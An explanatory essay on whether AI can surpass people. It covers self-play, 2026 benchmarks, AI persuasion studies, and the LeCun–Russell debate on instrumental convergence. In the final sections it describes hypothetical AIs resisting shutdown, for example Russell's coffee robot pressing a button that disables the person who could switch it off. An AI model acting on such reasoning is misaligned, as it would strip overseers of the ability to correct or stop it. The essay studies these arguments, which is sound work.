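Zhang and colleagues tested this on transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, using records of human games from the chess website Lichess. They trained three programs, each only on games by players rated up to a set limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included the moves and results but not the rules or the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the programs with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The program with a limit of 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

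To explain the difference, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 is not like one rated 2000 who does the same. Weak players go wrong in many different ways, so a vote cancels out their errors. In common positions, the moves in the 1500 data varied less than those in the other two sets, which fits this explanation.

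A rating of 1500 is ordinary for an amateur, and a chess program had already beaten the world champion in 1997, so the study matters here only as a counterexample to premise 1. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond any human expert.

A vote can produce the right answer even when every voter is usually wrong. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a world of fictional facts and 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew 20 per cent of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A language model trained on the experts' writing answered over 80 per cent of the questions correctly. The experts' errors were scattered over many alternatives, so the right answer was usually the most common one.

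Real people often share misconceptions, and then a vote repeats them. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, for example if lawyers write most of the text about contracts. It may also be able to combine facts that no one person knows. If one expert knows who wrote a book and another knows where that author was born, a model that learned from both might work out where the book's author was born.

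A model like this could outperform every individual across all subjects taken together, but on contracts, for example, it might be only about as good as the lawyers. To far exceed the best people in nearly every subject, a system probably has to learn from something other than people.

### Learning from results

Premise 2 is false because machines can also learn from the results of their own attempts. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It was given the rules but no human games, and it started by playing random moves.

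AlphaZero uses a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability p for each move, together with an estimate v of how the game will end. The program uses these to search ahead, which usually produces better moves than the network's first suggestions. It plays both sides of a game in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

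(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where π is the probability that the search gave each move, and the sum runs over all the moves. (The full formula adds a small penalty for large parameters.) Reducing the first term brings the estimates closer to the actual results. Reducing the rest brings the network's first suggestions closer to the moves that the search preferred. A better network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

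After four hours of training, AlphaZero played better than Stockfish, a leading chess program that was already far stronger than any person. The fully trained version won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. The four hours are a little misleading, because 5,000 specialised chips were generating practice games the whole time, but none of those games came from people. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes a similar result for an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, which rediscovered the standard corner openings that Go players study and found strategies outside traditional Go knowledge.

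Games are unusually easy to learn in this way because the rules are exact, the program can play millions of games against itself, and every game has a clear result. A computer can also check the results of some other tasks, such as whether code passes its tests or a calculation gives the right number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training on such "verifiable rewards" became central to systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The model attempts each problem several times, a program marks the answers, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

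With this method, a model that never solves a problem has no success to learn from. AlphaZero avoids this weakness by playing against itself, so its opponent always matches its strength and it can learn something at any level. More attempts help only if the model has some chance of solving the problem. If it has a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt, it has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

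*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that this limit is real. An earlier study found that the standard method often made models more likely to succeed on the first attempt but did not extend the range of problems they could solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it. This is the best evidence for a modest version of the imitation argument, because a model that only becomes more reliable at what it could already do is still limited by what it learned from people. The 2026 paper argues that models need some outside structure to learn the hardest problems. A teacher provides this for a child by setting easier problems first.

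Another limit is that computers cannot check the answers to many questions, a bottleneck that *SARL* (2026) also describes. It is easy to verify whether a program has broken into a computer. It takes longer to find out whether a message persuaded someone to donate, but researchers can count the donations. It may be unclear even fifty years later whether a foreign policy was wise. If human ability is a ceiling anywhere, it is more likely to be in political judgement than in hacking.

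### Whether intelligence has a single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly raises a different objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his website, The Technium, in 2017. He argues that "smarter than humans" has no meaning because intelligence is a mixture of many abilities rather than a single quantity like loudness. For example, a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person can do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence.

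*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that to give a system an overall score, somebody has to list types of task and decide how much each one counts, and that other people could choose different weights just as sensibly. Suppose a machine scores 9 at mathematics and 3 at reading faces, and a woman scores 5 and 8. If the two abilities count equally, she is ahead by 6.5 to 6. If mathematics counts for three-quarters of the total, the machine is ahead by 7.5 to 5.75.

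The weights don't matter, however, if the machine is better at everything. A machine that scored 9 at both would beat her under any weighting. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), makes this point with baseball. Playing centre field takes several skills, such as running, throwing and hitting. Every major league centre fielder is far better at all of these than the post's author, so it makes sense to call that player a better centre fielder.

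Kelly's objection does show that claims about general ability need a list of tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines generality as average performance over a stated distribution of tasks, within stated limits on time, memory and computing. Without these details, he argues, the claim that a system has general intelligence is undefined. He objects similarly to "human-level" intelligence, because people differ enormously and nobody has agreed which people to compare machines with. Anyone who predicts superintelligence should therefore say which tasks they mean and how good the best people are at them, which doesn't require measuring intelligence on a single scale.

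Some researchers agree with Kelly that intelligence is specialised but draw nearly the opposite conclusion about human ability. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that people are good only at a narrow range of tasks that mattered to their survival. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, but he is bad at chess by computer standards. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, a leading critic of language models, want the field to stop aiming for AGI and pursue "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead. Such an AI could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot.

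Goldfeder and colleagues still expect trade-offs. A system with limited resources that learns to fold both proteins and laundry will probably do each worse than a specialist would. Kelly uses the same reasoning to argue that no one machine will do everything better than people. But machines vary widely in computing power, and a large one may have enough for both jobs. Engineers can also combine specialists into one system, as Goldfeder and colleagues suggest, in the way that a company employs both chemists and lawyers. The combined system need not share the limits of any one specialist.

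A machine also does not have to be better than people at everything to be dangerous, since great skill at planning, persuasion or hacking could be enough. Kelly accepts that AI systems will surpass people in many ways. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is much more likely to have a mix of superhuman strengths and odd weaknesses than to be better than people at practically everything.

Gaps in an AI system's abilities can still protect people. If a system hacks brilliantly but loses track of its plan after an hour, people have a good chance of stopping it. To beat its opponents, a system must be good enough at everything its plan requires and better than they are at something that decides the outcome.

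### Whether there is room above the human level

Kelly also asks why people could not already be at the maximum, or close to it. They are in some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, where no machine can beat a careful player. But Silver and colleagues report that chess programs kept improving steadily for two decades after one beat the world champion, so human players were not close to the limit at chess. Because the brain evolved under limits such as having to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, it would be a strange coincidence if it were the best possible thinker at most other tasks.

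Computers have several advantages that could let them surpass people, and speed is the most obvious. Neurons seldom fire more than a few hundred times a second, while a processor's clock ticks several billion times a second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, and light travels through an optical fibre about two million times faster. These comparisons exaggerate the difference in thinking speed, because the brain has about 86 billion neurons working in parallel and a processor does very little in a single tick.

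A faster system is also not necessarily a better one. In the chess match, Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80 thousand, but AlphaZero won because it chose more promising positions to examine. Speed still helps, and AlphaZero also played better when it had more time. A system that thought exactly like a good engineer, but a hundred times faster, would do a year of her thinking in less than four days. She could not keep up with it, even if she could have had all of its ideas herself.

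People's memory and reading speed are limited too. They can hold only a handful of items in mind at once, and at 240 words a minute they need about seven hours to read a 100,000-word book. Chilson and Schwitzgebel include working memory and slow reading among people's well-known limitations compared with machines. Storage alone achieves little. Kelly gives the example of Google, which has a better memory than anyone, but nobody calls it a superhuman AI. A large memory is more useful to a system that can reason about what it stores. Such a system might notice that a method in one scientific paper solves a problem in another, when no person has read both.

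Perhaps the largest advantage is that programs are easy to copy. Each surgeon takes decades to train, but once developers have trained a model, they can run as many copies as they have chips for.

It is less clear whether a thousand copies of one researcher are worth a thousand different researchers. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author defend the possibility of very rapid AI progress in a paper, and its announcement, *rebooting the singularity*, led to an argument about this question. A critic objected that identical copies bring no new ideas or backgrounds. The co-author replied with the example of Ava, an imaginary researcher among the best in her field. Ava's copies could retrain and develop different ideas, while a laboratory that kept hiring people would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The critic thought a few copies would help, but that a company staffed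 entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots.

Suppose n copies of Ava together do n^γ times as much useful research as one. If γ = 1, a thousand copies do a thousand times as much, but if γ = 0.5, they do only about 32 times as much. The value of γ probably depends on the work. Copies can divide up a thousand separate calculations very well, but they are much worse at checking one another, because they make the same mistakes. In the same way, three judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time are no more reliable together than alone if they all make the same mistakes.

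### How far and how fast

If copies of an AI system can do research, they can work on improving AI, which is how Good expected an intelligence explosion to begin. The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch* quotes the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who doubts that great intelligence would be enough to start one. He points out that people with an IQ of 160 have never found a way to raise the intelligence of people with an IQ of 70. But engineers can rewrite a neural network or train it ten thousand times with different settings, which nobody can do with a person's brain. They have often produced programs that play games better than the engineers themselves.

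The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more careful criticism in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), which disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but objects to the growth that is supposed to follow. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold if it grew by 2 per cent a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

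Thorstad warns that rapid growth often slows. A 1960 model of world population fitted past data well and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and forecasters expect it to level off.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, and compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish go first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, each billion led to less than one. Computer chips kept pace with Moore's law, the observation that their capacity doubles about every two years, but only because companies spent far more money and hired far more people. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of eighteen.

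These figures are good evidence that AI research will get harder, but they don't show that progress will slow, because AI systems might do the extra research. Suppose the first doubling of AI ability takes a year, and each further doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the last. With a fixed number of researchers, the second doubling takes 18 months and the third takes 27. If each doubling also doubles the amount of research that AI systems can do, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. But if each doubling needs three times as much research as the last, progress slows even with the AI systems' help, and the second and third doublings again take 18 and 27 months.

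The dispute is therefore about whether the difficulty of the research grows faster than the supply of it. Thorstad is right that a claim as strong as Bostrom's needs strong evidence. Davidson and his co-author reply that there is evidence for strong growth, and that even a weaker version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying for safety. Neither side's argument supports a ceiling at the human level. A machine that matched the best people and then improved by 2 per cent a year would surpass them almost at once, even though that rate would never lead to an explosion.

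Experiments also limit the pace. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that progress needs only more intelligence. Cells take time to grow, and physicists need a collider to find new particles. If thinking takes a fraction p of a project's time, making it instantaneous speeds up the project by a factor of 1/(1 − p). A drug that needs one year of thought and nine years of trials would still take nine years. A mathematical proof could come much faster, because nearly all the work is thought. People have to wait for the same trials as machines do, though, so a machine could still choose better experiments than people would.

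Finally, no intelligence can predict a chaotic system such as the weather far ahead, because small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If the errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about twenty days. Politics and markets may be at least as hard to predict, so a machine's detailed plan for the next thirty years would probably go wrong. But a machine that competes with people only has to predict better than they do. A general who can forecast the weather five days ahead has an advantage over one who can forecast only three. Where neither people nor machines can predict what will happen, a machine can keep some money in reserve and change its plan when something unexpected happens, as careful people do.

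## How current AI systems compare with people

Researchers measure current AI systems mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. A high score may mean that a system beat the leading specialists in a field or only that it beat ordinary volunteers, depending on which people the researchers chose for comparison.

### Research mathematics

Professional mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that one problem can take an expert weeks. At the time of that post, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, solved 13 per cent of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new flagship model scored 98 per cent,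 which means it missed only one problem.

The people who wrote these problems already knew the answers, so even a perfect score would not show that a machine can do mathematics that people cannot. The score also depends only on the final answer, not a proof. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the mathematician Jay Pantone accepts two AI solutions to his problems as valid but notes that both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Another problem writer thought models got his problem wrong because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it.

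A harder test uses problems that nobody has solved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He picked only those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI models one attempt at each conjecture, with a $300 budget, a 72-hour limit and no human guidance. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

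Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, often with more money, Astra solved three more. One of these was a question from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It asks for n positive whole numbers such that no two different subsets have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős wanted to know how small the largest number, N, can be, and he conjectured that there is some fixed c > 0 for which

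N ≥ c × 2ⁿ

always holds. Repeated doubling gives N = 0.5 × 2ⁿ, and mathematicians had found sets that brought this down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the multiplier can be as small as anyone likes if n is large enough, so no such c exists and the conjecture is false.

Astra is compared here with everyone who had tried the problem in 95 years. It was not reliable, though. It solved this problem in two of four attempts, and two others in one attempt out of three. It also made 172 complete attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none of them. All the attempts cost over $220,000. Unreliability matters less in this kind of work than in most, because Lean can check which proofs are correct and the failures can be discarded.

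By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs that month. This count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost, so it is not a score.

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, which is often the harder part of mathematical research. But it may also understate what the models can do, since a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean.

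### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, but in spring 2026 the leading models could solve almost none. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. By 24 July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

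Astra's score depends on the software that connects it to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a set-up that uses features OpenAI designed for the model. This set-up preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long records of play.

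ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses the standard set-up to compare models from different companies on equal terms. For a comparison with people, the second set-up seems at least as fair, because human players don't have to forget their reasoning between moves. The set-up had also affected scores before Astra, as OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes.

Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. With the second set-up and the most reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels. It therefore did better than a typical person who could finish the level, but the result is little evidence of how it would do against the best players. That run cost about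 $17,000, while a human participant received $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game completed.

The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most human work. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### Persuasion

Persuading people, unlike playing a game, has no fixed rules. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with either a human or an AI system that argued for the policy, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI.

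The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics by vote, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat unrelated to politics did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each of 275 human persuaders separately, the best was still four points below the AI average.

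Speed and volume seem to explain most of the difference. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In a second study, two four-hour sessions of practice against the AI did not close the gap for the debaters. But when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

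If capability is a matter of results, an AI system that wins by typing faster is still better at persuasion, just as a combine harvester is better at harvesting even though it would lose its advantage if it had to cut one stalk at a time. Because the AI's advantage comes from speed, it might be much smaller face to face, where a listener can take in only so many spoken words a minute. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this.

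The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Each participant could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser increased it by about 7 pence.

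Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. One conversation with a machine therefore does not change many minds permanently, although a chatbot can talk to the same person every day. The study did not include experienced negotiators, politicians, or people whom participants already trusted, such as friends and doctors.

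### Research papers

AI agents have done much worse at open-ended research, where an agent can't quickly be told whether it is on the right track. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 for model usage and additional computing credits. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

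The agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented computers that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' first ideas also resembled the original authors' ideas.

The agents lacked judgement. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small datasets, many of them invented or picked by hand, gave up when the first results were poor, and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal would work. The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and those reviews raised many of the same problems. But over about fifteen rounds of review, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again.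 Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

They also needed some human help. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a fault in the software that ran the agents, gave them an extra day and asked them to rewrite drafts that nobody could follow. Even then, both papers were over the page limit, and NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one paper with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that one model or one piece of software caused them. They did not test Astra or Opus 5. The human standard was also very high, since the original authors were specialists who had spent months on their questions, and most people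 could not have written either paper.

Other AI-written papers have passed peer review. In 2025, the system AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues think such successes are weak evidence, because developers can submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

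### Whether the benchmarks can be trusted

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence is too complex for any machine to model, and they do not accept rising benchmark scores as evidence against this view. They say the scores are inflated because answers leak into the training data, many tests are badly built, and developers tune their models to the tests. If they are right, a model with a high score may have memorised answers and lack the ability the test is meant to measure.

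Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model has to fix real faults in open-source software and the software's own tests check the repair. The top systems scored nearly 80 per cent, but in February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. They report that OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct repairs. The audit also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

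Leaked solutions make a score too high, and tests that reject correct repairs make it too low. The audit is therefore a good reason to distrust the 80 per cent score, but it does not show that an accurate score would be lower. It also does not show that 59.4 per cent of the whole benchmark is faulty, because OpenAI audited the problems most likely to be faulty.

A later benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, uses private code to limit leaks into training data. When it came out in 2025, leading models scored about 23 per cent, while comparable models scored over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the scores differ partly because the new tasks are longer and harder. The models that scored 23 per cent are also older than Astra and Opus 5, so their result does not show what those newer models can do.

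Landgrebe and Smith give other examples. When researchers hid the wrong options in a multiple-choice test, some models could still guess them, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the test before. Some companies privately tried many versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best result. Astra's figures also deserve some suspicion. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI revised five published metrics after the launch. noze's blog post *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's score on a hacking benchmark drops from 100 to 39 per cent on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. If that is right, the drop is what Landgrebe and Smith would expect, although the rebuilt version may also be harder.

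GPT-5.4 Pro's results on FrontierMath give little support to the same objection, although OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems used in Epoch AI's test, along with their solutions. The model solved 25 per cent of those 28 and 55 per cent of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, though with so few problems the difference could be chance. There is firmer evidence of errors in the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 problems corrected and 7 removed in June 2026.

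The clearest test of the objection uses problems with no published solution. Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests using constantly renewed, unseen material will show that machines cannot cope with anything absent from their training. The Erdős conjectures come close to such a test. Epoch AI notes that the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model it tested was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68. Astra solved five of them. For another project, First Proof, mathematicians supplied ten problems whose solutions they had found but never published, and expert referees judged the answers without knowing who wrote them. On seven of the ten problems, an AI system's proof received at least one passing grade.

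These results show that leaked answers cannot explain all of the systems' performance, but they do not show how original the proofs are. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solvable by a small change to a known method that everybody had missed, and that experts will need time to tell whether a proof is of this kind. Landgrebe and Smith could also reply, as they did about chess, that mathematics is a logic system.

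The persuasion experiments are harder for them to answer because they name dialogue as one of the abilities that express human complexity, and no training data could contain the replies a particular stranger would give next week. Short exchanges about one policy are much narrower than ordinary conversation, but the machines did better in them than expert humans.

Landgrebe and Smith say it would be a mistake to treat bad benchmarks as support for their claim that AGI is impossible. A flawed test of an ability does not show that the ability is absent.

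### What it means for "surpassing people"

If surpassing people means beating experts at some cognitive task, machines have already done so in games, protein structure prediction and, more recently, persuasion by text. Persuasion is the clearest new case because the AI systems competed directly with trained people who had prepared and had money at stake.

It is less clear whether any system exceeds skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical work, the standard Shah and colleagues use for broad ability. Nobody has compared AI systems with skilled adults on a large sample of such work under equal conditions. Combining results from existing benchmarks would not help much, because researchers tend to build benchmarks around tasks that are easy to score, and the agents did worst on the task that was hardest to score.

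The results of 2026 give no reason to think any current system is superintelligent, since a superintelligent researcher would not have had both papers rejected.

None of these shortfalls supports the ceiling claim. The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from under 1 per cent to at least 62.7 per cent within months, so the first score was not a limit. Research judgement may improve more slowly because it takes a long time to find out whether a research decision was good. Two rejected papers by a model that Anthropic has since replaced cannot show whether AI research judgement will stay below the human level.

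## The argument that machines have no drive to dominate

Some people who expect machines to match human ability see no danger in it. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains. But he thinks they would have no reason to take over, because the urge to dominate comes from evolution and machines did not evolve.

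### Dominance and natural selection

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador set out this argument in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. Among our primate ancestors, they write, intelligence helped individuals to dominate others and to reproduce, so people easily assume that intelligence and the drive to dominate belong together. But intelligence is only a means of pursuing a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal. In animals, natural selection supplied goals such as survival and built them into the nervous system. In outline:

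1. People seek to dominate others because of drives that natural selection gave them.
2. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection.
3. Therefore, AI systems will not seek to dominate people.

LeCun and Zador support the first premise with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy, while the males often fight, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking is more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence.

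The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same case four years earlier. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) wrote that people who fear AI project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued that despots and serial killers are products of natural selection in one species of primate, and he found it telling that few people who predict disaster imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

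All three are right that intelligence alone supplies no goal. Chess programs have improved enormously since they first beat the world champion, and none has become hostile to its owner. Expecting a machine to seek power simply because it is intelligent is the mistake that Pinker describes.

But if intelligence doesn't bring a lust for power, there is no obvious reason why it should bring kindness either. The premise is close to the orthogonality thesis, which people who fear AI also rely on. One of them is Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he warns that intelligence can serve very bad goals, whether people's or the AI's own.

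The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because a behaviour can have more than one source. Most people buy food because they get hungry, but a caterer buys two hundred eggs without being hungry. To rule out dominance-seeking in machines, LeCun and Zador would need to show that nothing except natural selection could produce it.

Male elephants, the example used in this argument, fight for dominance because winning gives them access to mates. Dominance could also be a means to an end for a machine, if control over people or resources would help it reach its goal. The machine could seek that control without an elephant's hormones, as long as it could work out that control would help.

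LeCun has answered that instrumental goals, those adopted as a means to something else, drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. Otherwise, he argues, animals such as orangutans would try to dominate one another. But an orangutan that finds its own fruit would gain little by ruling other orangutans, so we would expect it not to try on either view. And instrumental goals can be powerful, as when people work for forty years to earn money, which nobody is born wanting.

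Evolution may also affect machines indirectly. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of ambition, rivalry and revenge, so a model could pick up some of these patterns even though it never evolved. Developers can train a model not to act on them.

### Whether AI is only a tool

A related argument is that AI is a tool, and tools don't want anything. In a passage reproduced in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Pinker mocks the idea that an "intelligent tool" would develop a lust for domination. LeCun tells Manyika that AI will remain a tool for scientists for a long time. He compares AI systems to research assistants who may be smarter than the person directing them, and says "we will still be their boss".

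His reason is that people use these tools to help themselves. That explains why people would want to stay in charge, but not how they could. A manager whose staff are cleverer than her stays in charge only as long as they do what she asks or she can replace them.

In 2019 LeCun gave a more precise version of the argument. Developers train an AI system in advance to do well on some objective, he wrote, and the system then carries out its task without regard to that objective, so it has no way to depart from its original behaviour. For example, a spam filter sorts messages in the way that scored well in training. It doesn't look for new ways to reduce spam, such as threatening the people who send it. LeCun thought that nobody yet had a good design for a machine that could devise new strategies for reaching an objective in the real world, rather than in games and simple simulations.

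This was a fair description of most AI systems in 2019, but it fits the agents of 2026 much less well. Developers now train models to complete long tasks on their own, rewarding the attempts that succeed. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested planned their own work and repaired their rented computers after crashes. They kept the computers running because the research required it, not out of instinct, which makes this an instrumental goal.

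An agent like this has a goal, whether or not it wants anything in the way people do. The tool argument says the goal came from a person's instructions, and it is right about that much, but the person didn't choose all the steps the agent takes to reach it.

The same agents also provide some support for LeCun's view, because they left much of their budget unspent when more experiments might have improved their papers. A system that used every resource that could help with its goal would have kept running experiments. Training a system to complete long tasks can therefore give it instrumental goals without making it pursue them relentlessly.

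### Russell's coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records an argument among several leading researchers that began when LeCun posted the 2019 article on Facebook. Elliot Olds, the first commenter to reply, argued that power and survival help with almost any goal. For example, an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being turned off, because it could make no money once it was off.

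Stuart Russell then gave a simpler example, a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. He described it with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, chance affects what happens next, and some outcomes earn rewards. A person in the model might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Russell wrote that the best plan for getting the coffee always includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the person will interfere. The robot presses it because it can't fetch coffee when it is off, even though it has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

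When Bengio asked LeCun to respond, LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in a "fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He argued that designers would include terms in the objective to prevent such behaviour, and could add more if they had missed something.

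Zador questioned whether disabling the person was the best plan. He argued that attacking people is risky unless the robot is all-powerful, because they may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. An all-powerful robot would have endless gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He compared Russell's solution to answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638, which is correct but not the natural choice.

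Russell replied that pressing the button was the best plan in the model he had defined, and that changing the model did not refute him. He added that a robot that stops anyone from ever switching it off is one of the things people are trying to avoid. LeCun compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people. He agreed that they would, but asked why anyone would leave out the brakes.

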